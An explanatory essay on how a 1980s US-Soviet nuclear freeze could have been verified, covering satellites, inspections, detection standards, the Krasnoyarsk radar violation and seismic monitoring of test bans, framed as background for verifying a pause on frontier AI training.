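# Verifying a Comprehensive Nuclear Freeze, and What Could Be Checked in a Freeze on Frontier AI

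## What the freeze would have stopped and how one side could watch the other

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Within two years this comprehensive nuclear freeze had a mass movement supporting it. In November 1982 versions of it appeared on 28 state and local ballots and won on 25, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a survey of the debate.

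Much of the argument was about verification, or how each country would know that the other had stopped. The Soviet Union was a closed society with a long record of refusing foreign inspectors, and each side already had roughly 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. Proposals to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems raise the same problem, since a rival can promise to stop and then continue in secret.

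Partial freezes were an old idea. In 1964 the United States offered to freeze the number and characteristics of both sides' long-range nuclear forces, but the Soviet Union refused because this would lock it into inferiority. Ronald Reagan objected in 1982 that a freeze would do the same to the United States. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, though the Senate never ratified the second. Both mainly capped launchers, because satellites could count them. Forsberg wanted to stop production and testing too. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) warned in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, that this would require monitoring far beyond anything in SALT.

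### Forsberg's proposal

In 1979, peace groups were already campaigning for a one-sided American moratorium. Forsberg told them that most Americans would back the idea if it bound the Soviet Union too, the historian Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She told Time in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral". Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out as a booklet in April 1980, and she gave the details in *A Bilateral Nuclear-Weapon Freeze*, published in Scientific American in November 1982.

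Taking the two texts together, both countries would stop:

- producing fissile material for weapons, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, without which no nuclear explosion is possible;
- setting off nuclear test explosions;
- fabricating and assembling nuclear warheads;
- testing, producing and deploying any missile whose purpose is to deliver nuclear warheads;
- testing, producing and deploying new types of aircraft, or more aircraft of existing types, where the main purpose is to deliver nuclear weapons.

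"Production" needed a definition, because a warhead has many hundreds of components and most of them are not nuclear. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology until 1976, pressed Forsberg on this in September 1982, in *Hearings* (1982) from the Federation of American Scientists, a lobby group of scientists and engineers. Her definition covered extracting fissile material, shaping the uranium, plutonium and hydrogen-fuel parts, and finally joining those parts to the rest of the warhead. It exempted enriched uranium for naval reactor fuel. A factory making electronics or casings that could be used in a warhead would therefore not have violated the freeze, and some enrichment plants could have kept running.

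The freeze would have allowed crews to repair existing weapons, fit new parts, and replace a missile or aircraft with a new one of the same type if repair was not enough. Supporters thought both sides could maintain their forces this way for decades, and pointed to B-52 bombers from the early 1960s that the Air Force expected to fly through the 1990s. Either navy could also replace an ageing missile submarine, as long as the new one carried only existing missiles. The freeze did not cover air defences and anti-submarine weapons without nuclear warheads.

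Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear warheads, was an awkward case because half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Without replenishment, a warhead would lose roughly a quarter of its tritium in five years and over two-fifths in ten. Supporters therefore proposed letting each side run just enough reactor capacity, under safeguards, to maintain its existing stock. Forsberg meant the freeze to last five or ten years while the two governments negotiated reductions, which kept the ageing problem small.

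These allowances make checking harder. A plant that may build like-for-like replacements is much harder to watch than one that has shut for good, because the other side has to count what leaves it and confirm that each item is the old model.

The freeze was hardest to apply to dual-capable systems, which are aircraft, missiles and ships that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. According to the National Academies, freeze supporters proposed three ways to handle them. Each country could keep building these systems in a conventional-only form, but an observer would need a way to tell the difference. It could build them only as one-for-one replacements. Or the freeze could leave them out and rely on the freeze on warheads to limit what they carried.

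### Several freezes under one name

The best-known version was a Senate resolution that Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982. It called for the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze", which left open nearly everything a verifier would need to know. The House rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 that August, then passed a heavily amended one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate shelved the Kennedy-Hatfield text by 58 to 40 in October 1983.

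Nobody ever wrote an authoritative treaty text. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), an opponent's pamphlet, compared several of the resolutions and ballot questions and objected that they were all too simple. That criticism was fair, within limits. California's voters endorsed a halt on "all nuclear weapons, missiles and delivery systems", while the Michigan and New Jersey ballot questions added instructions on where to spend the savings. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), staff members Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas sketched something closer to a treaty, but their model differed from Forsberg's. It would have closed the final assembly plants for missiles while letting factories keep making and installing missile components. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed its own version at the United Nations.

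| Version | Missile flight tests | Dual-capable systems | Non-nuclear defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg, 1980–82 | None | Three options, no final choice | No new limits |
| Federation model, 1982 | No new designs; a limited number of firings of existing missiles | Cap on numbers and nuclear payloads; modernisation allowed | Left for later |
| House resolution, May 1983 | A halt, without detail | No detail | Includes air defences against nuclear bombers and threats to missile submarines |
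| Soviet proposal, October 1983 | No new types; firings of deployed types could go on | Left for negotiation | Left for negotiation |

People who disagreed about whether "the freeze" was verifiable were often talking about different agreements. Critics complained, for instance, that Forsberg's version let the Soviet Union keep improving its air defences against ageing American bombers. The House responded by adding air defences to its resolution, and critics pointed out that this created a new set of things to verify.

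### Watching from outside

The United States would have relied first on national technical means, the diplomats' term for a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and seismic sensors. These work without anyone entering the other country. In *The freeze*, a sceptical essay from January 1983, the physicist Lewis describes how the SALT negotiators got around decades of deadlock over inspection. They agreed that each side could use its own intelligence to check compliance and that neither would deliberately interfere with the other's monitoring.

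Paine and Karas catalogued what the Americans had. Their list runs from spy satellites to tourists:

- Imaging satellites photographed the ground. Analysts who noticed something new in the digital pictures from one type, the KH-11, could ask for a closer look from another, the Big Bird, or from satellites that sent back high-resolution film. Weather satellites told the controllers which areas were free of cloud.
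- Infrared warning satellites detected the hot exhaust of a rocket. Three of them sat in geosynchronous orbit, keeping pace with the Earth's rotation, one over the Eastern Hemisphere and two over the Western. They also had sensors for nuclear explosions in the open air.
- Listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China covered the main Soviet missile ranges. A satellite called Rhyolite picked up telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.
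- Radars tracked dummy warheads as they fell towards the Kamchatka Peninsula or the western Pacific. A giant fixed radar in Alaska, Cobra Dane, followed the high part of the descent, and a shipborne one, Cobra Judy, followed the last part.
- Seismic stations around the world registered underground explosions.
- Human sources included agents, defectors, émigrés, military attachés and travelling businesspeople, and analysts also combed through whatever the Soviets published.

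Reconnaissance aircraft flew along the borders with cameras and side-looking radar. The Navy had underwater microphones across the oceans and groups of satellites that located ships by their radar and radio signals.

The systems were more useful together. For a missile test, a KH-11 image might first show preparations at the launch site. The warning satellite would detect the launch, giving radar crews in the North Pacific time to get ready. Rhyolite would collect the telemetry as the missile climbed, and the radar ship would observe the warheads coming down. To hide a test, the Soviets would have had to evade all of these at once.

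Paine and Karas were arguing for the freeze, and a list of equipment does little to show how likely any given violation was to be caught. All of the equipment also had more trouble with production, since a machine tool under a factory roof is much harder to observe than a missile in flight or a silo under construction. Lewis judged national technical means reasonably comprehensive for deployment and for testing, apart from small underground explosions, but wrote that "Production is another matter." Lowenthal and Freedman, who were not defending either side, reached much the same conclusion. They thought deployment was the easiest of the three to monitor and full flight tests were readily visible. They considered tests of single components harder to see, though also less useful to a cheat, and production difficult to monitor.

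### Asking the other side to help

Cooperative measures are steps that the inspected country takes to make itself easier to observe, such as exchanging data or leaving roofs open so that satellites can see in. SALT II already included some. Soviet negotiators handed over figures on their own forces, though only after a long delay. The treaty also required the bomber and reconnaissance versions of an aircraft to differ in a way that was visible from outside and affected what the aircraft could do. Forsberg suggested another such measure, in which each side would service its missiles at times it had announced beforehand, possibly with an observer present.

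In talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union had agreed to let the United States place sealed "black boxes" with sensitive seismometers on Soviet soil. The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel cited this agreement in the freeze's favour in *The freeze and the counterforce race*.

On-site inspection means sending people to a facility, either on visits or to permanent posts. The Soviets had resisted it for decades, but by 1982 they no longer refused it entirely. Detailed inspection procedures existed on paper for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the test-ban negotiators had adopted the same principles. Under their scheme, a suspicious country would make a series of requests, and the other had to respond to each. This would lead either to a visit or to what Paine and Karas called a prima facie case that the other country had something to hide. Moscow had also offered to accept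 some inspection of its civil nuclear power programme by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons.

None of those precedents covered a weapons factory. Paul Warnke, who had been the chief American SALT negotiator and supported the freeze, told the federation's hearing that a production ban would need new arrangements. Inspectors would have to visit each known plant at least once to confirm that it had been dismantled, and satellites could then watch for any sign that it had restarted. For a lasting freeze, Warnke also wanted challenge inspections, which one side could demand when it saw something suspicious.

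The last part of the verification system was the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent US-Soviet body dating from SALT I. When one side's sensors picked up something questionable, its delegates raised the matter there in private and the other side explained. The commission could only discuss what somebody had already noticed. Duckett, who had spent a decade in senior CIA posts, said that it had settled such issues quickly and to "almost everyone's satisfaction", and thought that a somewhat stronger version could head off disputes that would otherwise be impossible to settle. The Soviet freeze proposal relied heavily on the commission, along with national technical means and, "if necessary", further cooperative measures.

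### Who believed what

Freeze supporters argued that existing intelligence, cooperative measures and a reasonable amount of inspection would give ample warning of any significant violation. They also thought a total ban would be easier to check than a partial one. They applied the standard of proof from SALT, under which small-scale cheating did not matter much. Each side already had tens of thousands of warheads, so they believed the Soviets would gain little by secretly building a few more.

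The Reagan administration said that nobody could verify the freeze. Officials expected to have very low confidence in any check on warhead fabrication, even with highly intrusive inspection, and they did not accept that a ban on nuclear tests was verifiable either. They also thought the risk was unequal, because the United States, as an open society, would visibly keep its word while the Soviet Union might not. But they opposed a freeze whether or not anyone could verify it. Robert Dean of the State Department told the federation's hearing that the freeze's drawbacks were "profound", starting with the military balance it would fix in place. Verification was only one of the officials' objections, so their estimates of it deserve some skepticism, as do the supporters' estimates.

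The doubts of arms controllers who had defended SALT and a test ban as verifiable were more telling. They trusted the same sensors and used the same standard as the freeze's supporters, but still thought a comprehensive freeze was a different sort of problem. Some believed that checks on warhead fabrication and on small or dual-capable systems might work in principle but would be too intrusive for either government to accept. SALT II had needed elaborate rules just to settle which Soviet aircraft counted as heavy bombers, and tactical aircraft and cruise missiles looked even harder to handle.

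Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-time government consultant, raised a more practical objection at the hearing, which was that nobody had done the technical studies. He estimated they would take about two years. In the meantime, he said, the two governments could bring a test ban, a cutoff in fissile material and SALT II to signature in a couple of months, given the political will. The administration also had not agreed internally on how to verify its own, less demanding proposal by the time its arms-reduction talks with Moscow broke off at the end of 1983.

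## Deciding how much detection would be enough

No set of sensors detects everything, so calling a treaty verifiable means deciding how much undetected cheating to accept. Intelligence officials speak of monitoring confidence, the estimated chance that they would detect a given violation. Someone then has to decide how high that chance must be, and for which violations. The SALT negotiators of the 1970s used a standard they called adequate verification. They wanted to detect any violation large enough to affect American security in time to respond, and accepted that smaller ones might go undetected.

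The Reagan administration asked for more. Reagan (1983) told the Los Angeles World Affairs Council on 31 March that arms agreements "must be effectively verifiable" and that "We cannot gamble with the safety of our people". Dewey (1987) wrote in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that "effective" in practice meant more on-site inspection. The administration did not define the standard with a number, and Reagan conceded in 1985 that "absolute verification is impossible" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). In August 1987, with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in sight, his negotiators stopped asking for short-notice inspections at every relevant facility and settled for inspections at a handful of declared ones. Part of the reason was probably that a complete ban on those missiles was easier to check than a limit on their number, but the administration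 also wanted this treaty, whereas it had never wanted a freeze.

### Why opponents saw a one-sided restraint

The opponents' case began with Soviet secrecy. The Heritage Foundation argued that without inspectors on the ground, national technical means were the only practical check on a freeze. Satellites could not tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or a dozen, or whether engineers had made it more accurate by changing its guidance software. Dewey pointed out that Soviet analysts, by contrast, could learn key facts about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings.

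Opponents also said that the Soviets had cheated before. At his first press conference as president, in January 1981, Reagan said that they "reserve unto themselves the right to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat", a line that Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* later cited. In Los Angeles, he spoke more mildly of "increasingly serious grounds for questioning their compliance" with agreements in force.

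American cheating, on the other hand, would come out through the press or opposition politicians. If all this is right, a clause that nobody can check restrains only the Americans. Dewey's example was a ban on nuclear tests. If the United States stopped testing and the Soviet Union secretly went on, only Soviet weapons would improve.

Heritage also argued that a government that wants to preserve a treaty tends to convince itself that the other side is complying, whether or not it is. As evidence, it cited the Standing Consultative Commission, where American delegates raised each probable violation of SALT I, their Soviet counterparts told them they were wrong, and the Americans eventually let the matter drop. If Heritage was right, better satellites would not have helped much.

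The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the size of the violation. In *Freeze verification*, an article from early 1983, Christopher Paine complained that the administration called parts of a freeze unverifiable without saying which parts, or whether Soviet cheating on them would be a real threat. The argument also applies to any other agreement with Moscow, since Soviet secrecy and American wishful thinking would threaten it too. That includes the agreement Reagan promoted in the same Los Angeles speech, which would have halved the number of ballistic missiles and cut warheads by a third.

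### Why supporters would accept poor odds

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in September 1982 that the explosive equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs would devastate either the United States or the Soviet Union, and that each could deliver at least that much even after a surprise attack. If one side hid a few hundred warheads, the other could still retaliate on that scale.

The Heritage Foundation considered such talk of "overkill" misleading. The United States planned to strike only in retaliation, and by then it might have lost most of its land-based missiles, most of its long-range bombers and almost half of its missile submarines. But Heritage itself credited the United States with 2,107 "equivalent megatons", a measure of destructive power against cities. Less than a fifth of that would have had to survive and get through to reach the federation's 400. Heritage's stronger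 argument was that the surviving weapons should be able to destroy Soviet military forces as well as threaten cities. A planner with that aim runs short of warheads much sooner.

The federation also expected that getting caught would hurt the cheater. Moscow would have signed a freeze to bind the United States. If it was caught cheating, the Americans would probably resume building weapons with special vigor and refuse new agreements for a long time. The strategist Herman Kahn had coined the term "type III deterrence" for this fear of angering the other side.

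Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, said that American officials called anything below a 50 percent chance of detection "low confidence", but that a Soviet planner thinking about cheating would probably see a somewhat less than even chance of getting caught as "a prohibitively high risk". The federation quoted this in support of the freeze. Brown himself did not champion the freeze, and Reagan quoted him against it in Los Angeles.

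Brown's remark depends on how much a cheat stands to gain and lose. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and that p is the chance of getting caught. On average, it gains from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, or equivalently if p is smaller than G / (G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that makes this calculation. If the loss and gain are equal, it takes 50 percent. If getting caught brings no loss, the government gains from cheating unless detection is certain.

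Brown and the federation assumed that L was large compared with G, while many opponents thought L was close to zero. The two sides could therefore have agreed on what every satellite could detect and still disagreed about whether a 40 percent chance of detection was enough.

The federation proposed its own standard, which called for high confidence for the most significant parts of a freeze. For the rest, it would accept low to moderate confidence in the short term, as long as the chance of detection over the long term was better than even. A low annual chance of detection can meet that long-term condition. If each year's chance is independent, 15 percent a year comes to about 56 percent over five years.

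That assumption may well not hold. A plant that nobody notices in its first year is probably well hidden, so the satellites may keep missing it. But a secret project involves more people as it goes on, and any of them might talk. The federation counted defectors, dissidents and accidents among the risks a Soviet planner would have to worry about.

### How many hidden warheads would matter

Suppose the Soviet Union had secretly built 100 warheads a year for five years. The extra 500 would have added 2 percent to a stockpile of 25,000, and adding 10 percent at that rate would have taken 25 years. Building 1,000 a year would have cut that to two and a half years, but the Soviets would have had a far larger operation to hide.

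The percentage depends on the total one divides by. Heritage counted about 7,500 warheads on the Soviet Union's strategic forces, and 500 more would be nearly 7 percent of those. The calculation also assumes that the watcher knows the total. An intelligence agency that uncovers 100 hidden warheads can't rule out another 1,000 elsewhere.

Some experts would have tolerated much more than 2 percent. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a hearing panel in March 1983 that it would be hard to argue that an increase of less than about 50 percent had any real effect on the strategic balance (transcript in the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze*, 1983). By his estimate of the stockpiles, a 50 percent increase meant 10,000 to 15,000 additional warheads.

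Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, agreed with Fainberg about the balance. But they were meeting in a Senate office building, and Stone asked him to imagine real senators in the room. Thousands of extra Soviet warheads, he said, "would be more than this Senate office building would tolerate". William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether it would be significant if the Soviets could make another 1,000 warheads while the two sides negotiated. Frank von Hippel, the federation's chairman, said that it would, though not enough to undercut the value of an agreement. Even the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who thought the Soviets were observing the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, admitted that a reading of 151 "rings a political bell" that 149 does not, although the measurements were not precise enough to distinguish the two.

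Stone was describing an obstacle to ratification, but the senators he described would also provide the penalty for cheating that the federation's argument needs. If American politicians dismissed small violations because analysts called them harmless, a Soviet planner would have little to fear from getting caught. So supporters had to claim both that small-scale cheating didn't matter and that the United States would react to it furiously. These claims are awkward to defend together before a Senate committee, but they are compatible, because a violation can be militarily trivial and still be good evidence that the other government is acting in bad faith.

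Paine told the same hearing that the standard of verification people demanded depended on how fragile they thought the nuclear balance was. Someone who believes that small shifts in the balance decide world events will want intrusive inspection to catch every Soviet improvement. Paine disagreed with that belief, and better sensors would not have settled the disagreement. He thought the balance was stable over a fairly wide range of numbers, so he was willing to accept low confidence about marginal changes in exchange for stopping the process as a whole.

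### What the Soviet record showed

The premise that the Soviets cheat can be checked against their record. The SALT I complaints are poor evidence either way, because people who had followed the same cases disagreed about how they ended. The Carter administration conceded in 1979 that Moscow had repeatedly exploited ambiguities in its treaties, but said that in each case the Soviets had stopped the activity or later information had cleared the matter up. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, told the Los Angeles Times that Carter's officials had resolved their concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties".

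The formal charges came later, in January 1984, when the administration reported seven "violations and probable violations", partly to satisfy a group of conservative senators. It said that the evidence was inconclusive in three of them. Various outside experts thought it was inconclusive in all seven. That October the senators secured the release of a much harsher report, in which a presidential advisory committee found 17 "material breaches" and ten suspected ones. Reagan had held on to the report for ten months and did not endorse it. A White House official told Time that embracing it, even if they believed it, would be "the kiss of death for arms control". This is good evidence for Heritage's claim about psychology. Even an administration inclined to believe the worst of Moscow had a reason to overlook possible violations, because it wanted to keep negotiating.

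By March 1985 there were 14 charges against the Soviet Union, rated from certain to questionable. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that "our security has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance", and the Pentagon had not decided to ask for extra money to compensate. Supporters of the freeze had similarly said that small violations would not harm US security.

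One of the charges was far stronger than the others. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to build early-warning radars only on its borders, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, so building one might let a government prepare a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ten-storey radar was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,200 miles of Soviet territory.

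The satellite was on a "routine sweep", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983). Accounts differ on how long construction had been under way by then. Dewey put it at about 18 months and said American intelligence had not known to look there. The Los Angeles Times put it at several years and attributed the delay in detection to cloud and the long Arctic night. A workshop that assembles warheads is much smaller than this radar and can look like any other factory.

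People who disagreed about much else agreed that the radar broke the treaty. *Radar Violation*, a letter to the editor in the Los Angeles Times, recalls that four prominent supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, called it a violation in 1984, before the administration published its own finding. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* explained that it was badly placed for that but ideally placed to close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The radar may therefore have been a clear violation with a fairly modest purpose.

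Soviet officials knew that the radar was a violation. In December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because its antenna faced inward. George Washington University has since published the note. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly in October 1989, when he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was as big as the Egyptian pyramids and was "an open violation". The Los Angeles Times reported his speech in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

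So the opponents were right that the Soviet Union would break an arms treaty and deny it for years. Krasnoyarsk also weakens the supporters' theory of deterrence, more than it weakens their faith in satellites. Soviet planners must have known that the Americans would eventually notice a ten-storey radar. One American official thought they could have complied by building it on the border at somewhat higher cost. If that is right, they accepted near-certain discovery to save some money. That makes sense only if they expected discovery to do them very little harm, or if nobody in Moscow weighed that harm against the savings.

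The Soviet Union also ran an illicit biological weapons programme, in violation of a 1972 convention that had no inspection system. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, mentions it alongside a failed American accusation. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and toxin weapons, which it called "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and Reagan repeated this as fact in his Los Angeles speech. The evidence failed to persuade many friendly governments, and some concluded that they could not trust the United States on such matters. Any standard of verification has to allow for false alarms as well as missed violations, but neither side in the freeze debate said much about false alarms.

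### What happens after a discovery

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the arms control agency, studied the problem of enforcement two decades before the freeze. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He took up the problem for a wider audience in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?".

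Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought that the injured country might hold back to protect other policies that mattered more to it than a violation it could no longer undo. That left military responses, and Roberts explains a distinction Iklé made between them. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have stood without the treaty. The injured country might, for example, build the weapons it had given up. This is a weak deterrent, and Iklé summed up the cheat's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A cheat who escapes detection comes out ahead, and one who is caught is no worse off than before, so L is zero in the algebra above.

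A punitive response goes further and leaves the cheat worse off than if it had never signed. It also requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to accept a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race. He doubted that democracies would make that sacrifice. The federation's prediction that the United States would renew the arms race with special force assumes that a democracy would.

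Krasnoyarsk is a fair test of the disagreement, and for several years Iklé's pessimism looked justified. Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted Moscow to clear up old charges before any new agreements, and the State Department preferred clearer treaties. In 1988, five years after the radar's discovery, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

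Washington eventually succeeded by refusing to sign anything else. It began to hold up nuclear arms negotiations over the radar in 1988, according to Asia Times. Mikhail Gorbachev offered that October to turn the radar into an international space research centre, but American officials wanted it gone. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, judged that the most plausible solution was for the Soviets to dismantle the radar and salvage part of their investment for other uses. The new Bush administration kept up the pressure, and in October 1989 Shevardnadze announced the demolition along with his admission.

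The penalty took more than six years to work, and it depended on a Soviet leadership that badly wanted new treaties. The delay did little damage because the Soviets stopped building in 1988. A secret warhead plant, however, would have kept producing during the dispute. At 100 warheads a year, six years of argument after the discovery would have added 600 warheads, or another 2.4 percent of the stockpile, to whatever the plant had already made. The federation's analysts would have called that addition harmless, but Stone's senators would have disagreed.

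A comprehensive freeze might have made it even harder to respond to a violation, because cancelling the treaty over a minor one would have released the Soviet Union from every other restriction. At the Federation of American Scientists hearing in September 1982, one questioner said that the more a treaty covers, the harder it becomes to decide when to declare a violation, and that he was not sure the United States knew what it would do about a small one. Paine wanted to match remedies to kinds of violation and to decide which violations would justify ending the treaty and which deserved a lesser response. A president would then have had options between cancelling the treaty and doing nothing. If the list had become public, though, the Soviet Union would also have learned which violations it could commit without ending the treaty.

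## Checking a ban on nuclear explosions

By 1982 governments had been arguing for more than twenty years about how to verify a test ban. A 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, so both countries tested underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit each underground test to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT or roughly ten Hiroshima bombs. Britain joined them in 1977 for talks on ending tests altogether. The talks stopped in 1980, and in July 1982 the Reagan administration declined to resume them, giving verification as the main reason. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, American officials also suspected that Moscow had broken the 150-kiloton limit.

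An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. Seismologists therefore had to pick out any secret test from among thousands of earthquakes. They also had to measure the size of open tests to check that they stayed within the 150-kiloton limit.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982), Lynn Sykes, a professor at Columbia University, and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey argued that seismologists could already verify a total ban down to very small explosions. Their method first rules out the obvious earthquakes.

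Analysts work out where the waves started by comparing their arrival times at several stations. If the data are good, the location is accurate to within 10 to 25 kilometres. Well over half of the world's seismic events start far enough out to sea that underwater microphones would show whether they were nuclear explosions, which make an unmistakable sound in water. Analysts can also rule out explosions by depth. Anything below 15 kilometres is an earthquake, because the deepest nuclear tests had been about two kilometres down and almost nobody had ever drilled as far as ten. In the Soviet case, these two checks left about 0.5 percent of the world's earthquakes to examine further, or around 100 a year above magnitude 3.3.

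To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare two kinds of waves. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions, which mostly produces compressional waves. These travel through the Earth's interior like sound and reach a station first. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other along a fault. The break is three to twenty times larger than the cavity and shattered rock created by a comparable explosion, and it takes longer to form, so more of the energy goes into long, slow waves that travel along the surface.

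Seismologists give the event a magnitude for each kind of wave. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from compressional waves with a period of about one second. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the earthquake's surface waves are usually several times larger, which gives it a higher Ms. On a graph of one magnitude against the other, the earthquakes and the explosions form separate groups.

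In 1972, for example, a station at Eilat in Israel recorded an Arctic earthquake with an mb of 5.9 and a Soviet test, about as far away, with an mb of 6.3. Although the test had stronger body waves, the earthquake had much larger surface waves.

Sykes and Evernden plotted 383 shallow earthquakes from a six-month period alongside American and Soviet explosions. Only one earthquake fell among the explosions, and it was the smallest in the sample, from the south-west Pacific, where the network was weak. In another sample of 948 events, the checks on location, depth and magnitude identified every one as an earthquake.

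Both samples left out earthquakes below magnitude 4.5, and smaller events are much harder to identify. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explained that surface waves from small events are often too weak to measure from outside the country. Chemical explosions in mines and quarries also become a problem at this size. They push outward on the rock just as a nuclear explosion does, so comparing the two magnitudes does not distinguish them from nuclear explosions.

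Seismologists had been overconfident before, in the early 1960s, when they expected that explosions would not produce Love waves, surface waves that shake the ground from side to side. Then tests in hard rock in Nevada produced many of them. The explosions were releasing strain already stored in the rock, which set off something like a small earthquake, but nobody had worked this out in time for the 1963 negotiations. Sykes and Evernden thought the confusion had helped defeat President Kennedy's attempt at a total ban. By Sykes's estimate, the smallest test that seismologists could identify with 95 percent confidence had since fallen from about 20 kilotons to one or two.

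### How small a test the stations could catch

Sykes told the Federation of American Scientists at its March 1983 hearing that stations outside the Soviet Union could identify tests as small as about 1 kiloton in hard rock or 2 kilotons in soft rock. If the Soviets muffled the explosion in a large cavity, the threshold would rise to 10 kilotons. Adding 15 stations inside the country would lower it to about 1 kiloton even in that worst case.

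| Assessment | Stations outside only | Stations inside as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sykes and Evernden, October 1982 | About 1 kiloton; 2 in a salt cavity; 10 in dry, loose sediment | About 0.5 kiloton; 1 in a salt cavity |
| Sykes to the Federation of American Scientists, March 1983 | 1 kiloton in hard rock; 2 in soft rock; 10 in a large cavity | Below 1 kiloton in either rock; about 1 in a large cavity |
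| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | About 1 kiloton with no evasion; 10 against any credible evasion | About 5 kilotons against evasion, with expert opinion ranging from 1 to 10 |

Sykes's article and hearing testimony differ on cavities. The article put the limit for a salt cavity at 2 kilotons, because the Soviets could not reasonably build and maintain one large enough for a bigger test. It gave a figure of 10 kilotons only for a test in dry sediment. Sykes did not explain the change at the hearing, but the difference mattered little to the case for a ban, which relied on stations inside the Soviet Union.

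Muffling a test in a cavity is called decoupling. In an ordinary test, the bomb sits in a narrow hole, and the blast pushes hard enough to make the surrounding rock flow, which produces strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the blast spreads over a much larger wall, and the rock springs back instead of flowing. This can shrink low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, so a muffled 1-kiloton test would look like a chemical explosion of about 15 tons. High-frequency waves shrink by a factor of only about seven to ten, which is one reason seismologists wanted stations close enough to record them.

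*Summing Up*, Hafemeister's guide to the later test-ban treaty, gives the cavity's radius as 20 to 25 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A 1-kiloton test would therefore need a hole 40 to 50 metres across, and a 10-kiloton test one roughly 90 to 110 metres across. The Soviets would have had to excavate the cavity and dispose of the rock or brine without American satellites noticing. They would also have had to predict the yield of an experimental bomb, because a device designed for 1 kiloton that produced 5 would need five times the volume. Radioactive gas might have leaked out, as it did from about 30 percent of Soviet underground tests. Only one muffled test above a kiloton had taken place, a Soviet one at Azgir, and the cavity there reduced the seismic waves by a factor of about ten rather than 70.

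A cheat could also try to hide a bomb's seismic waves in those of a large earthquake. The cheat would have to keep the bomb ready for an earthquake that nobody could predict, then set it off within about 100 seconds of the first waves arriving. A Norwegian station recorded a similar case, in which a Soviet test of about half a kiloton followed a large earthquake by roughly a minute. The explosion was invisible in the ordinary recording, but it stood out once analysts filtered out the low frequencies.

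The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried about mines. The United States had about 20 mines where chemical blasts of around 0.2 kilotons were common, and the Soviet Union probably had similar ones. A muffled nuclear test of 5 kilotons could look like a chemical blast of 0.1 kilotons. Mining companies usually fire a large blast as a series of small charges, and the delays between them seemed to leave a recognisable pattern. However, a blast without this pattern was not necessarily nuclear. The office therefore wanted the Soviets to announce large chemical explosions beforehand and allow inspections. Most experts thought 5 kilotons was a realistic limit with such rules and a good internal network.

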